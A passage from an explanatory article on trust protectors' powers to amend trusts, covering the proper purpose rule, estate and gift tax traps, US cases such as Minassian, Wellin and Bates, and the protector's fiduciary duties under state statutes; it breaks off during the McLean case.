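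The purpose of a power is fixed on the day the settlor grants it, and good faith does not excuse using it for an improper purpose. To identify the purpose, a court looks at the trust deed, the surrounding circumstances and documents written to accompany the deed, such as a letter of wishes from the same time. Wishes that the settlor forms later may guide a trustee in choosing among proper uses of the power, but they are not evidence of its purpose. Richards's reason was that the deed creates rights for beneficiaries and duties for trustees, so they need certainty about what it means.

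This is a problem for the idea that a protector is the "living embodiment" of the settlor. The Wang brothers were alive in 2005 and wanted the transfer, but it still failed. A protector who knows exactly what a dead settlor came to want in old age has no stronger claim to make such a transfer. Settlors who want their protector to be able to redirect the whole fund need to say so when they create the trust, in the deed or in an accompanying letter.

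The judgment leaves room for them to do that. Wong's lawyers argued that nobody could ever use such a power to destroy the basic character of a trust. Counsel for another family member, Tony Wang, proposed that a trustee must use every power for the existing beneficiaries unless the deed expressly says otherwise. Richards rejected both as absolute rules and held that the answer depends on the particular deed. The judge did not treat clause 8 as a power of amendment, but thought there was "no doubt a strong presumption" that a power of amendment is not for altering a trust's purpose. Protectors can still take that presumption as a warning, although it did not decide the case.

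Briggs and Richards confirmed in 2026 that the proper purpose rule applies to protectors who are fiduciaries. In their example, a protector breaks the rule by withholding consent to one decision to make the trustees give way on another that does not need consent. American law is similar. According to the comments on the Uniform Act, even a trust director with "absolute" discretion must not use a power for a purpose other than the one it was given for. The American Bar Association article also applies the idea to protectors who are not fiduciaries, so a protector with power to change beneficiaries cannot replace the settlor's family with their own.

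The daughter's $100,000 a year therefore fails even under the widest wording. It does nothing for the grandchildren and is unrelated to the changed circumstances that justified the amendment. If the protector is a fiduciary, adding it also breaches the rule against acting with a conflict of interest.

Drafters can expressly ban self-benefit, but the usual wording may leave a gap. The deed in *Grand View* let the trustee delegate its clause 8 power, provided the delegate did not use it in favour of themselves, their estate or the creditors of either. That list does not cover a delegate's daughter. It closely matches a test in American tax law that concerns whether the holder of a power can get at the money, not whether the holder might favour a relative. A settlor worried about favouritism should also bar the protector's family by name or description.

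### When the power itself costs tax

A settlor has a strong tax reason to give somebody else the power to change who benefits. Under the federal estate-tax regulation in LegalFix's *Revocable transfers*, with some exceptions, property that someone has given away still counts in their taxable estate if, at death, they had power to "alter, amend, revoke, or terminate" another person's enjoyment of it.

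A protector who can amend a trust may have a tax problem of their own. American tax law treats a person with a "general power of appointment" over property much like its owner. A power is general if its holder can use it in favour of themselves, their estate, their creditors or their estate's creditors. Under the IRS's gift-tax regulations (1999), a power to amend a trust counts as a power of appointment if it can affect who enjoys the property, whatever the trust instrument calls it. The IRS's estate-tax regulations also treat an unlimited power to amend as a general power. Using or giving up a general power can be a taxable gift, and if the holder dies with it, the property can fall into their taxable estate.

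The protector of the college trust can amend any term, which on paper includes naming themselves as the beneficiary. If they die in office, the tax authority could add $10 million to their taxable estate, even though they never took any of the money. Their executors could reply that the proper purpose rule had always prevented the protector from taking it. That is a decent argument, but it would be safer to avoid the dispute by including one sentence in the trust instrument.

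That sentence either limits the protector to benefiting particular people, such as the settlor's descendants, or expressly excludes the protector, their estate and the creditors of both. With either limit, the power is no longer general, but drafters still have to watch for several traps in the IRS regulations:

- Paying the protector's legal obligations counts as paying the protector. If the protector must support a young child, a power to pay for that support can be general even though the child gets the money.
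- An unrestricted power to dismiss the trustee and appoint oneself brings the trustee's powers with it. If the trustee could pay money to that person, the tax rules treat the person as already able to take it.
- A beneficiary may hold a power to pay for their own health, education, support or maintenance without making it general. A power to pay for their "comfort, welfare, or happiness" is too loose.
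- A beneficiary who uses a power to give away their own interest has made a gift. A grandchild serving as protector could owe gift tax after redirecting their income from the trust to a cousin.

A change can also make an older trust lose its exemption from the generation-skipping transfer tax. This tax applies to some gifts that pass over a generation, such as those from grandparent to grandchild, but many trusts that were already irrevocable in 1985 are exempt. In the ruling about the dissolved law firm, the IRS decided that the trust would keep its exemption because the new trustee clauses were administrative, did not move any benefit to a younger generation and did not extend the time before the property had to vest. Only the family that asked for the ruling can rely on it, but it gives other drafters an idea of what is safe.

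### Leaving the shares alone

For tax purposes, the safest amending power is one that cannot affect the beneficiaries' shares. IRS regulations do not treat a power as a power of appointment if it lets the protector change only administrative terms and so cannot substantially alter who benefits from the property. Many drafters grant only this kind of power for that reason alone, and the specific amending powers in the Texas list are nearly as limited.

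Apart from tax, there are good reasons to limit a protector's power to move money between relatives. All of them will press the protector for money, and whoever loses out is likely to consult a lawyer. Professional protectors may refuse the job or charge more for the risk. Beneficiaries who are planning a career or buying a house also need to know that their income won't depend on staying friendly with the protector. The uncertainty can last a long time. In *Grand View*, the final ruling came 17 years after the transfer.

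An administrative power is still useful. It might have been enough to lift Joseph Pulitzer's ban on selling the *World* shares, although the newspaper's admirers could have argued that keeping it alive was a purpose of the trust. But a protector with only this power could not help the grandchildren when their college closed, even knowing what change was needed. The family would have to return to court and try to meet the harder test for changing dispositive terms.

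Drafters can try something in between, such as letting the protector replace any institution that closes with a comparable one. This carries little risk and would solve the college problem, but it would not help if the college stayed open and lost its accreditation, or dropped the subject that a grandchild wanted to study. Settlors appoint protectors because they are bad at predicting what will go wrong, and the narrower the protector's power, the more it depends on that prediction.

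A wider version would cover all of these problems. It would let the protector change the conditions for a payment, but not who receives it or the maximum amount, and would bar any change that benefits the protector or their relatives. A protector with a grudge could still require full-time study, knowing that one of the grandchildren is too ill to take more than a class or two. A court would then have to decide whether that was a proper use of the power, probably with no direct evidence of the protector's motive.

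## When have courts upheld or struck down a protector's amendment?

Few American courts have ruled on a protector's amendment. The courts that did rule mostly considered whether the trust instrument's wording allowed the change, and paid much less attention to the protector's reasons for it. They have upheld an amendment that helped one side of a pending lawsuit, and another that made the protector harder to remove.

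### The widow's protector

Zaven Minassian's trust became irrevocable when he died in Florida in 2010. As trustee, his widow, Paula, could then pay herself income and capital for her health, education and maintenance. Under the trust's terms, meeting those needs mattered more than preserving the capital. Whatever remained at her death would go into a "separate trust share" for each of Zaven's children, Rebecca and Rick.

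The children sued Paula, demanding accounts and alleging breach of fiduciary duty. She replied that they had no right to sue because they were not beneficiaries of her trust. She said the trust would end when she died, and their money would then go into new trusts. The children argued that their "shares" would be parts of one continuing trust. The trial court found the wording unclear and let the case go on.

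Paula then used a clause that let her appoint a protector after her husband, Zaven, died. The protector could "correct ambiguities that might otherwise require court construction", or fix a drafting error that defeated Zaven's intent. An amendment had to benefit the beneficiaries as a group or further Zaven's "probable wishes in an appropriate way". Within those limits the protector had "sole and absolute discretion", and any amendment bound everyone.

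She chose William Andersen, the lawyer who had drafted the trust. Andersen rewrote the disputed article so that anything left at Paula's death would go to "a new trust" with a share for each child. His amendment wrote Paula's argument in the lawsuit into the trust instrument.

The trial court struck down the amendment. It now thought the original wording was clear and supported the children, so there was no ambiguity to correct. It also held that the amendment did not benefit the beneficiaries as a group, because Paula could do as she wished without accounting to the children.

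In *Paula Minassian v. Rebecca Rachins and Rick Minassian* (2014), the Florida Fourth District Court of Appeal reversed that decision. The children had argued that a trustee cannot delegate discretion to somebody else. The judges answered that the settlor, not the trustee, had granted this power, and that Florida's version of section 808 of the Uniform Trust Code allows it. The children also claimed that a trust could lawfully be modified only through the procedures elsewhere in Florida's code, but that would have left section 808 without effect.

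The judges disagreed with the trial court about the wording. One article ended the widow's trust at her death, but according to the next, Zaven did not want a "Common Trust", and the one after that used the word "shares". Because the document was ambiguous, the judges could consider outside evidence, and they relied on evidence from Andersen, who had spoken to Zaven once in person and once by phone. He testified that the couple's lives "revolved around horse racing and legal gambling", that Zaven wanted Paula to go on living that way, and that Zaven had expected the children to sue. Andersen's firm always recommended separate trusts. The judges concluded that Zaven had apparently chosen this structure to stop the children from challenging Paula's spending, and that the amendment carried out his intent.

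The court reasoned that Zaven had preferred a protector to a judge for resolving ambiguities, and that taking the job away from the protector would violate his intent. The result looks unfair, because Paula picked the protector after losing a motion and he rewrote the disputed clause in her favour while the case was still running. But the court's view is a fair reading of a clause about ambiguities that would "otherwise require court construction". People often discover an ambiguity only when they start fighting over it, so a power that lapsed as soon as somebody sued would be of little use. The clause also limited what Andersen could write. If the original wording had clearly created one continuing trust, he would have had to show a drafting error.

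This defence justifies the power better than it justifies letting Andersen use it. Andersen had drafted the unclear clause he amended, and his own explanation was the main evidence of what it meant. The opinion lists a lawyer from his firm as Paula's counsel in the appeal, where she defended the amendment, and the children later sued the firm over the trust. The judges treated Andersen's past role as a qualification, because as the drafter he was "privy to what the husband intended". They did not discuss his conflict of interest or ask whether he had used the power for its proper purpose, which would have meant finding out whether he would have made the same amendment if nobody had sued.

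The amendment did not end the children's lawsuit against Paula. Back in the trial court, they alleged that she had dissipated the trust's assets because of a gambling problem. The court dismissed their claims against her, ruling that they were not beneficiaries under the amended trust. In *Rachins v. Minassian* (2018), the Florida Fourth District Court of Appeal reversed the trial court again. Florida's statute counts anyone with a future interest in a trust as a beneficiary, and the children would receive whatever was left in Paula's trust, even if it reached them through a new one. They also belonged to a narrower class of "qualified beneficiaries", which includes living people who would receive property if the trust ended today. The judges let the lawsuit proceed even though they accepted that Zaven may have wanted to prevent it.

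Andersen's amendment was therefore valid but nearly useless. He could decide which trust the children's money would pass through, but relabelling the trusts did not remove the rights that the statute gave to the people next in line. By then, Zaven had been dead for eight years, and Andersen had died before the children served him with their claim. The appeal judges had still not considered whether Paula misspent anything.

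### A protector who made himself harder to remove

Keith Wellin, a wealthy investor, created an irrevocable trust in 2009 under South Dakota law. He named his three children as beneficiaries, and they also served as trustees. On November 20, 2013, he appointed a lawyer, Lester Schwartz, as protector. The same day, Schwartz replaced the corporate trustee and announced several amendments. One gave the protector power to represent the trust in any lawsuit where a trustee was also personally a party. Another changed the procedure for removing the protector.

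In early December the children liquidated a family partnership whose assets included 896 Class A shares in Berkshire Hathaway. They set aside about $50 million for a debt owed to their father and divided the remaining $95 million among themselves. Schwartz sued, saying that Keith had meant the trust to provide for his grandchildren as well. The children said they had taken the only responsible course, because the trust would otherwise have faced a $40 million tax liability.

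In April 2014, in *Schwartz v. Wellin et al*, Judge David Norton of the U.S. District Court for the District of South Carolina held that Schwartz, the trust protector, could not be the plaintiff. South Dakota's rules let trustees sue on behalf of a trust but do not mention protectors, and Schwartz had suffered no personal loss. Schwartz pointed to the litigation amendment, but Norton replied that courts, not private parties, decide who may sue. Norton also declared the amendment invalid because it increased the protector's own power. That December, the court withdrew its ruling on the amendment's validity as unnecessary, but the amendment still did not let Schwartz sue.

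But Schwartz could appoint a trustee, who could sue. The children tried to dismiss Schwartz on April 29, 2014, but named no replacement until July. On May 2 Schwartz appointed Larry McDevitt as a trustee. The U.S. District Court held in October that the dismissal had failed because the instrument required that there "shall always be a Trust Protector". McDevitt's appointment was therefore valid, and he took over the lawsuit.

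Keith had died in September. In October the children dismissed Schwartz again, this time with a successor ready, and the successor promptly dismissed McDevitt. The outcome now depended on Schwartz's other amendment. Originally, once Keith was dead or disabled, the children could replace the protector whenever they liked, as long as the new one was not related or subordinate to them. Under the amendment, they had to wait until November 20, 2018, and could then ask, at most once every five years, for a committee of three outside trust lawyers to consider replacing the protector. The children would choose one member, the protector another, and those two the third. The amendment required the committee to consider whether the children were looking for someone less likely to honour Keith's intent.

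Norton upheld this amendment in *Schwartz v. Wellin et al* (2015), in which McDevitt was by then the named plaintiff. During Keith's lifetime, the instrument let the protector amend the trust's "administrative provisions" and how beneficiaries would benefit, but not who they were. A separate clause let protectors give up powers or "modify to a lesser extent" any power in the instrument. In April 2014 Norton had read that clause as barring protectors from expanding their own role. Norton now openly reversed that reading, reasoning that the clause gave an extra permission, useful for tax purposes, and that Keith had used the words "no authority" where he wanted to restrict the protector.

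Norton added that Keith lived for ten months after the amendment and could still have dismissed Schwartz, but did not. A court could also remove a protector who neglected their duties.

The amendment has some merit. Children accused of emptying a trust should not be free to dismiss their accuser, and a committee of outside lawyers seems a reasonable way to decide. But Schwartz wrote the amendment before the liquidation, and it ruled out even the committee for more than four years after Keith's death.

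The ruling also gives other protectors less support than it appears to. The children did not dispute that the removal clause was administrative, although who can dismiss the protector matters much more than how often the trustee sends out accounts. Norton closely analysed the wording of the power but not Keith's purpose in granting it. Keith's silence may not mean much either. A South Carolina appeal opinion by Konduros, which reversed an order for the trust to pay about $50 million, mentions that a bank acted as special conservator for Keith. A conservator manages someone's property under a court's authority, so Keith may not have been entirely free to dismiss anybody.

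### Pressure on the settlor, or on the protector

Undue influence is pressure strong enough to replace a person's free choice with somebody else's. It can make a will or a trust void. Applying this rule to a protector's amendment is more complicated because the person under pressure may not be the one who signs it.

In 2016, Austin Bates, a retired airline pilot in poor health, was divorcing Kay, his wife of 57 years. He had become involved with his caretaker, Lindi Davis, whom he later married. According to his family's lawsuit, he feared that the women in his life would press him to change his estate plan. He therefore put his assets into a trust that he could not amend, and gave his estate-planning lawyer, Paul Deloughery, the power to amend it. At Austin's death, the trust would give 45% to Kay, 45% to his three daughters and 10% to Lindi.

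This plan lasted about six months. In March 2017 Deloughery added a clause that disinherited anyone who contested an amendment. In May he removed Kay altogether and made Lindi the only person to receive income after Austin's death. The trustee could also give her capital for any purpose. The daughters and Lindi's sons from an earlier marriage would share whatever remained at her death.

Kay and the daughters sued Lindi. They alleged that she had brought Austin to Deloughery's office and demanded changes in her favour while Austin sat beside her and said nothing. The probate court dismissed the claim. It accepted Lindi's argument that pressure on Austin was irrelevant, because he had no power to amend the trust and nobody alleged that she had unduly influenced Deloughery. The court then enforced the new clause and disinherited all four women for suing.

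In *Bates, et al. v. Bates, et al* (2021), the Arizona Court of Appeals reversed this ruling by two votes to one. Under the state's trust code, a trust is void to the extent that undue influence "induced" its creation. The majority noted that the statute does not require the influence to fall on the person who signs, and read "induced" to include indirect causes. The trust's terms also required Deloughery to make reasonable inquiries and help achieve Austin's objectives, so pressure on Austin could corrupt the information Deloughery acted on. The majority thought that otherwise a manipulator could escape liability by getting a vulnerable person to do the "dirty work".

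Judge Samuel Thumma dissented. Only Deloughery could amend the trust, and the family had not alleged that anyone unduly influenced him or that he acted in bad faith, the instrument's own ground for overturning an amendment.

On these allegations, the majority's view seems better. Under Thumma's rule, a protector who honestly passed on the wishes of a manipulated settlor would have made a valid amendment, because nobody had manipulated the protector. A settlor who wanted an arrangement to keep pressure out could hardly want that result. But the facts may have favored Lindi more than the family suggested. According to an unsigned affidavit that Deloughery called "generally correct", he interviewed Austin without Lindi present, and Austin said he wanted to provide for her but not give her the property outright. The amendment was broadly consistent with that. When Lindi came back in 2018 to demand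 more, Deloughery resigned. The court sent the claim back without expressing a view on its merits and did not strike down the amendment.

Austin's trust was poorly designed for the danger he had in mind, because it stopped him from making changes under pressure but told the protector to find out what he wanted. In *Trust Protector's Amendment Challenged By Beneficiaries* (2021), the Arizona law firm Fleming & Curti advises settlors to give a protector specific directions and some limits, and does not think every protector should have power to change beneficiaries. The firm's lawyers sometimes serve as protectors of trusts they have drafted, but it says they try to be clear about which powers they will accept.

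Once the settlor is dead, anyone who wants an amendment has to persuade the protector to make it. The majority's reasoning would cover a beneficiary who bullied or manipulated a protector into signing, since it requires only that undue influence caused the amendment. Thumma would probably agree, but he assumed without deciding that someone can bring an undue influence claim over pressure on a protector. Such pressure would be hard to prove because it usually happens in private, but Arizona law presumes undue influence in some cases, such as when a person has a confidential relationship with the document's creator, takes an active part in procuring the document, and is one of its main beneficiaries. Thumma thought the presumption did not apply to Lindi, who had no such relationship with Deloughery. It might apply to a beneficiary who was also the protector's carer or financial adviser.

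### An ex-husband becomes a beneficiary

Suzanne Ron objected during her lifetime to what her trust's protector did, but without success. In 2012 she and her husband, Avi, each created a trust to use a federal gift tax exemption. Hers was for their three children. Avi was the trustee and Gary Stein the protector. Stein could add as beneficiaries any charity, any descendant of Avi's parents, and any such descendant's spouse except Suzanne.

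Stein added Avi, who is a descendant of his own parents, though the drafter may have been thinking of nephews and nieces. The couple's divorce became final in 2017. Two years later Suzanne sued, alleging that Stein had helped Avi move about $1.3 million of the couple's shared property into the trust.

In *Ron v. Ron* (2020), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal of all her claims against Stein. Texas law gives a spouse no independent tort claim for the wrongful disposal of shared property, so she could not sue Stein for conspiring in it. Texas's law on fraudulent transfers applies to people who receive the property, and Stein had received nothing. Her remaining claim was that he had breached a fiduciary duty to her, but she was not a beneficiary, and the judges thought that Stein owed duties at most to the trust and its trustee, Avi.

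The courts did not decide whether adding Avi was valid. Suzanne might have had no objection in 2012, when they were married, but it is hard to believe she wanted an ex-husband to share her children's trust. The children were better placed to object, because a new beneficiary could reduce what they received, but they would have had to challenge a benefit to their own father. Norton noticed the same reluctance in the Wellin family, whose adult grandchildren could have complained about the $95 million but chose not to sue their parents.

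### When the text is clear enough without a protector

A December 2025 Ohio ruling concerned a protector's interpretation of a trust, not an amendment, but it shows that the reasoning in *Minassian* can lead to the opposite result. Karen Apple and her husband owned hundreds of acres of farmland. Six weeks before she died in 2021, she amended her trust to make her son, Scott, the only manager of a company that held about 400 acres in trust for her daughter, Sonja. Scott and his sons farmed land belonging to the company. The amendment also allowed for a protector, whose reading of Karen's intent would be "binding and conclusive on all parties".

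Sonja, as trustee, dissolved the company in 2022. Scott had already asked for a protector, and a senior lawyer at the firm that wrote the trust appointed one. The protector agreed with Scott that Karen had not meant to let Sonja dissolve the company on her own while it still owned land that a descendant could farm.

In *Apple-Chamberlain v. Apple* (2025), the Ohio Court of Appeals interpreted the trust and the company's operating agreement itself instead of deferring to the protector's view. It found nothing in either document that prevented the dissolution and ruled for Sonja on that point. The trust allowed a "current beneficiary" to ask for a protector, and the court read this narrowly to mean someone with a present interest in the particular trust concerned. Scott would benefit from Sonja's trust only if she and all her descendants had died.

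In both the Florida and Ohio cases, the trust had a clause making the protector's view final. The Florida judges accepted that view because they found the trust's text ambiguous, while the Ohio judges thought the text answered the question. Such a clause is less secure than it sounds because judges can disagree about whether a text is ambiguous, and the trial court in *Minassian* took both positions.

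### Changing the rules and moving the money

None of these disputes produced a lasting judgment that a protector's amendment was void. Norton came closest when ruling on the litigation amendment, but later withdrew that ruling. Courts clearly upheld two amendments. Both were made under express powers, and neither changed how much anyone was due to receive. Andersen changed how the children's money would reach them, and Schwartz changed a procedure.

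Deloughery's amendment moved most of an estate's benefit from one part of a family to another, and the Arizona majority wanted to know how it came about, even though the instrument made such amendments binding. The Wang family's transfer in *Grand View*, which failed under the proper purpose rule, fits this pattern, although a trustee made it rather than a protector. These cases are too few to prove a rule, but a protector planning to move money should expect much closer questions than one updating procedures.

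A well-worded amendment could not override the law outside the trust. Andersen's amendment did not stop Zaven's children from suing, and Schwartz's did not give a protector the right to sue. Objectors also weakened their own cases by choosing the wrong person to sue or the wrong argument to make. Suzanne Ron sued over a duty that Stein did not owe her, and the Wellin children conceded that the removal clause was administrative.

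All four amendment disputes reached the appeal judges or Norton before a trial on the protector's reasons. Andersen gave evidence in a deposition, but nobody contradicted it. No judge in these cases has yet decided between a protector who claims to have followed the settlor's wishes and a witness who says otherwise.

The case law is also recent. The Arizona majority traced the first use of "trust protector" in a reported decision to a 1992 Virginia bankruptcy case. According to JD Supra, the magistrate judge who first considered Stein's motion in *Ron* remarked on how little authority there was. The Fifth Circuit's opinion in that case is unpublished and, with limited exceptions, not precedent.

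Reported cases are even less informative about amendments that nobody contests. If the protector of the college trust replaced the closed college with "any accredited college" and the heirs did not object, the change would never appear in a law report. The families in law reports tend to be rich and were often already fighting, so their cases cannot show how often a protector's amendment goes wrong.

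The lack of a lawsuit also doesn't mean that the beneficiaries are content. Some never hear about an amendment, and others may decide that a challenge is too risky. When Austin Bates's daughters challenged an amendment, the probate court took away everything they still stood to inherit. They regained the chance to argue their case by one vote.

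## Does a protector owe fiduciary duties, and can the settlor remove them?

Most American statutes on protectors treat them as fiduciaries for at least some powers. Settlors can usually weaken that duty, and in some states, such as Delaware, they can remove it. But a protector without fiduciary duties still has to answer to the courts, as a 2013 Bermuda case over a family trust of about a billion dollars showed.

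The duty matters most when the protector does nothing or has a personal interest in the decision. Suppose a grandchild in the college trust asks for an amendment. A fiduciary has to consider the request, even if they refuse it, while a protector without fiduciary duties can probably ignore it. A fiduciary who owns part of a rival college must also keep that interest out of the decision or stand aside. A non-fiduciary might be allowed to make a choice that happens to benefit them, as long as they use the power for its proper purpose.

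### An old job or a new one

Alexander Bove, a trust lawyer who wrote a practice manual on protectors, thinks "protector" is a new name for the trust adviser, an outsider whom American settlors had long used to direct a trustee's investments. Treatises and courts have regularly treated advisers as fiduciaries, so on this view protectors are fiduciaries too. An advantage of this view is that judges can apply decades of cases about advisers to protectors.

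Most commentators distinguish protectors from advisers, according to Marshall (2013) in *Trusts & Estates Law*, because protectors have powers that advisers historically lacked, such as ending a trust or settling disputes between the people involved. Marshall also complains that people who equate the two roles rely on a 1965 *Harvard Law Review* note that never mentions protectors.

This shows that the jobs differ, but not that protectors should have fewer duties. If someone who picks shares for a trust must be loyal to the beneficiaries, it would be odd to require less of someone who can abolish the trust.

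A better argument against Bove starts with why advisers had duties. The lawyer Kathleen Sherby, quoted in an American Bar Association article, explains that advisers usually exercised powers that naturally belong to a trustee. By that reasoning, a protector who directs investments takes on the trustee's duties along with that part of the trustee's work. Choosing new beneficiaries is not normally a trustee's job, so the adviser cases are less relevant to a protector who does that.

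Courts outside America reached a conclusion like Bove's without relying on advisers. In *Rawcliffe v. Steele* (1993), an Isle of Man judge held that a protector must consider in good faith how to use the powers "from the point of view of the beneficiaries".

### Who watches the protector?

In *Trust Protectors, Agency Costs, and Fiduciary Duty* (2006), Stewart Sterk analyzes protectors' duties in terms of agency costs, the losses that arise when one person acts for another and their interests differ. A trustee might charge too much or invest lazily because the money belongs to somebody else. A protector can reduce these losses by monitoring the trustee, but the protector also acts for other people. Sterk asks whether the protector owes enforceable duties to the beneficiaries or to anyone else, and how the protector's powers change the trustee's responsibilities. Sterk suggests that the answers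 may depend on why the settlor appointed the protector and which powers the protector has.

Philip Ruce, drawing on Sterk's article, calls the protector "at its core, an agent", as quoted in lecture slides from Stetson University. This is only partly right, because an ordinary agent has a living principal who can give new instructions, ask for an explanation or end the arrangement. A settlor who has died can do none of these, so a protector's agency costs may be higher than an ordinary agent's.

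In his reply to Sterk, *Trust Protectors: Who Will Watch the Watchmen?* (2006), Gregory Alexander asks who will supervise the protector. A second protector could do it, but would need supervision too. Trust law usually relies on the beneficiaries, who have money at stake and can go to court. But they can hold a protector to account only if the protector owes them a duty that a court can enforce.

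Ausness proposes that the law impose duties of good faith, loyalty, impartiality and independence on protectors, but let settlors modify them in the trust instrument. In the college trust, impartiality would stop the protector from favouring one grandchild out of affection, and independence would stop them from automatically approving the trustee's proposals. A settlor who wanted the protector to favour the poorest grandchild could write that into the instrument.

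This seems a sensible default. A family that copies a protector clause from a form book has probably not thought about fiduciary duty and would be surprised to learn that its protector could take sides.

The argument for letting settlors go further and remove the duties is that they can already give someone a power of appointment that carries no fiduciary duties. *Making Directed Trusts Work* (Morley and Sitkoff, 2018) gives a typical example. A husband leaves property in trust to pay his widow an income, and lets her choose in her own will which of his descendants will receive the capital. She can leave everything to one child because he visited more often. Nobody expects her to be impartial, since her husband wanted her to use her own judgment.

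Morley and Sitkoff led the drafting of the Uniform Directed Trust Act. They report that the drafting committee thought it was too late to require a fiduciary duty for every power over distributions, whatever the merits, because too many estate plans depended on powers without one.

The comparison works less well when the protector is a paid stranger. The widow knows the family, and her husband chose her partly because of her attachments. A lawyer who can redirect the same money doesn't have those reasons to act on personal preference. Settlors can trust a lawyer that much, but it is reasonable to require them to say so plainly.

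### What the statutes do

State statutes combine these positions in different ways. They also have to define a trustee's liability for obeying a protector, because if the duty of either the trustee or the protector is reduced, beneficiaries may have to rely on the other.

| Statute | Is the protector a fiduciary? | Can the settlor remove the duty? | When is a trustee liable for obeying? |
|---|---|---|---|
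| Section 808 of the Uniform Trust Code | Presumed to be, unless a beneficiary | Probably, but the section does not explain how | If the direction is manifestly contrary to the trust's terms, or the trustee knows it is a serious breach |
| Uniform Directed Trust Act | Yes, for powers the Act covers | Only as far as a trustee's duty could be cut back | For wilful misconduct |
| Delaware | Presumed to be | Yes | For wilful misconduct |
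| Missouri, since 2012 | Yes, by default | Yes, for most powers | For bad faith or reckless indifference, by default |
| Texas | Yes | Only if the protector's sole power is to hire and fire trustees and similar officers | For wilful misconduct |

Section 808 treats a protector as "presumptively" a fiduciary, who must act in good faith "with regard to the purposes of the trust and the interests ...". The old wording appears in a 2012 Missouri Senate bill that replaced Missouri's version of the section. The presumption is a weak point because the section does not explain what overcomes it. A clause that calls the protector a non-fiduciary might be enough, but one that gives "absolute discretion" might not, since trustees often have absolute discretion and are still fiduciaries.

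Delaware's statute is clearer and expressly lets the trust instrument provide that a protector acts "in a nonfiduciary capacity". Michigan does not allow this. Clark (2025), in *Private Wealth 2025*, says the Texas rule applies whatever the instrument provides. That is nearly right, but there is an exception for a protector who only hires and fires and does not appoint themselves.

The Uniform Directed Trust Act gives whoever holds a power over the trust, whom it calls a trust director, the same duties as a trustee "in a like position and under similar circumstances". A protector who can only replace the name of a closed college therefore has a trustee's duties when making that decision, but no duty to invest the $10 million. Settlors can reduce a director's duties as far as they could reduce a trustee's. In most states, that means they can excuse careless mistakes but not bad faith.

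Morley and Sitkoff note that the Act's approach also avoids arguments over titles. South Dakota's statute sorts people into investment advisers, distribution advisers and protectors, and one person can be all three. Under the Act, all of them are directors, and their duties depend on their powers.

But the Act exempts several kinds of power, and a protector may hold few other powers. It exempts non-fiduciary powers of appointment, the power to hire and fire trustees, beneficiaries' powers over their own interests, and settlors' powers over trusts they can still revoke. It also exempts any power that a non-fiduciary must hold for a tax plan to work, such as a power to swap trust assets for others of equal value.

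A doctor who gives a medical opinion under the terms of a trust, for instance on whether a beneficiary is sober, can be a trust director but has no duty or liability under the Act. Without this exception, few doctors would presumably agree to help.

The exemption for powers of appointment corrects what Morley and Sitkoff regard as a drafting error in other states' statutes. Delaware's statute, if read literally, could make the widow in their example a fiduciary, because she directs who receives trust property and her husband's will does not mention her capacity. A court would probably avoid that result, but she might have to pay for a lawsuit to find out. However, the exemption also means that a protector with power to move money between relatives may owe fewer duties under the Act than one who can only change the investment rules.

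Missouri Revised Statutes' *Powers to direct* (2013) contains a version of Sterk's suggestion that duty should depend on the power. A protector who directs, approves or vetoes the trustee's investments and payments has the same duties and liabilities as a trustee. A protector who changes the trust's terms, replaces trustees or ends the trust is still a fiduciary by default, but is not accountable as a trustee. So in Missouri, approving one $100,000 payment can carry a heavier duty than rewriting the clause under which the trustee makes all such payments. The rewrite is much more dangerous for the beneficiaries, but approving payments may carry the heavier duty because it is a trustee's ordinary work.

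### Who pays for a bad amendment?

Suppose the protector of the college trust replaces the closed college with a private business school and requires the trustee to pay each year's fees in advance. The protector secretly owns a third of the school. All three grandchildren enrol, the trustee pays $300,000, and the school goes bankrupt in October without refunding anything.

Under section 808 or the Uniform Directed Trust Act, the protector has breached the duty of loyalty and should have to repay the $300,000. The trustee did not know about the conflict and followed an amendment that looked valid, so the trustee owes nothing. If the protector has no money and no insurance, the trust bears the loss.

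If the trustee knew who owned the school, section 808 fits the case well, because it makes a trustee liable for obeying a direction they know is a serious breach of the protector's duty. Under the Uniform Act, liability depends on whether complying was wilful misconduct. The Act does not define that term, but a trustee who knowingly helps a protector profit at the grandchildren's expense will find it hard to argue that the term doesn't apply. Delaware defines it as intentional wrongdoing, which excludes even recklessness.

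The tests differ more if the trustee only had suspicions. For example, the trustee might see the protector's name on the school's brochure and decide not to ask about it. An ordinary trustee, acting alone, would be careless not to look into it. In Missouri, the trustee in this example could be liable for reckless indifference. The trustee might escape liability under section 808, because a suspicion is not knowledge, and under the Uniform Act, because not asking is hard to describe as wilful.

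The trustee often has no duty to ask. In Texas, for example, a directed trustee need not monitor the person giving directions, advise that person or warn the beneficiaries that the trustee would have decided differently, unless the trust instrument requires it (Texas Legislature). The Uniform Act has a similar rule and also excuses the director from monitoring the trustee. But the trustee still has a general duty to keep beneficiaries informed, so the $300,000 would appear in the accounts even if nobody explained it.

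The "manifestly contrary" test covers a different mistake, an amendment that plainly exceeds the protector's power. If this protector could amend only administrative terms, the new college clause would fail that test, and a trustee who read the instrument and paid anyway would be liable under section 808. The trustee is safer if the limits of the power are arguable, as they were in *Minassian*.

If a trustee carries out a valid amendment badly, the mistake is the trustee's own fault. For example, the ordinary rules on trustee liability apply if the trustee sends the fees to the wrong bank account.

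The beneficiaries do worst if the settlor also removed the protector's fiduciary duty, as Delaware allows. They cannot then sue for breach of that duty, though they might still argue that the protector committed fraud or used the power for an improper purpose. The trustee, who did not know about the conflict, is not liable. Under section 808, the waiver might even help a trustee who did know, because there would be no breach of fiduciary duty to know about.

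Morley and Sitkoff argue that it makes sense to put the main responsibility on the person who has the power. Otherwise the trustee has to second-guess every direction, and the settlor has paid for two decision-makers to do one job. In principle, the beneficiaries lose a claim against the trustee and gain one against the protector, but the new claim can be worth much less if the trustee is a bank and the protector is a retired neighbour. A settlor who relies on this arrangement should check that the protector has insurance.

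### *McLean* and the duty to watch

Robert McLean's trust raised the question of whether a protector who can dismiss trustees must also monitor them. A car accident in 1996 left McLean quadriplegic. The lawyer Patrick Davis referred him to another lawyer, J. Michael Ponder, who won a large settlement. The money went into a special needs trust, which pays for extras without disqualifying a disabled person from government benefits. McLean's grandmother was formally the settlor, and Ponder became the protector, with power to remove trustees and appoint new ones.

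The first trustees, who included Merrill Lynch's trust company, resigned in May 1999. Ponder replaced them with Davis, Davis's law firm and Daniel Rau. According to the later lawsuit, the new trustees had sent Ponder many clients, and he had shared some of the fees with them. McLean and his lawyer allegedly warned Ponder in 2000 that the trustees were misspending the money, which Ponder denied. Davis and Ponder both resigned in July 2001. McLean's mother, Linda, became a trustee a year later and sued on the trust's behalf, claiming it had lost more than $500,000.

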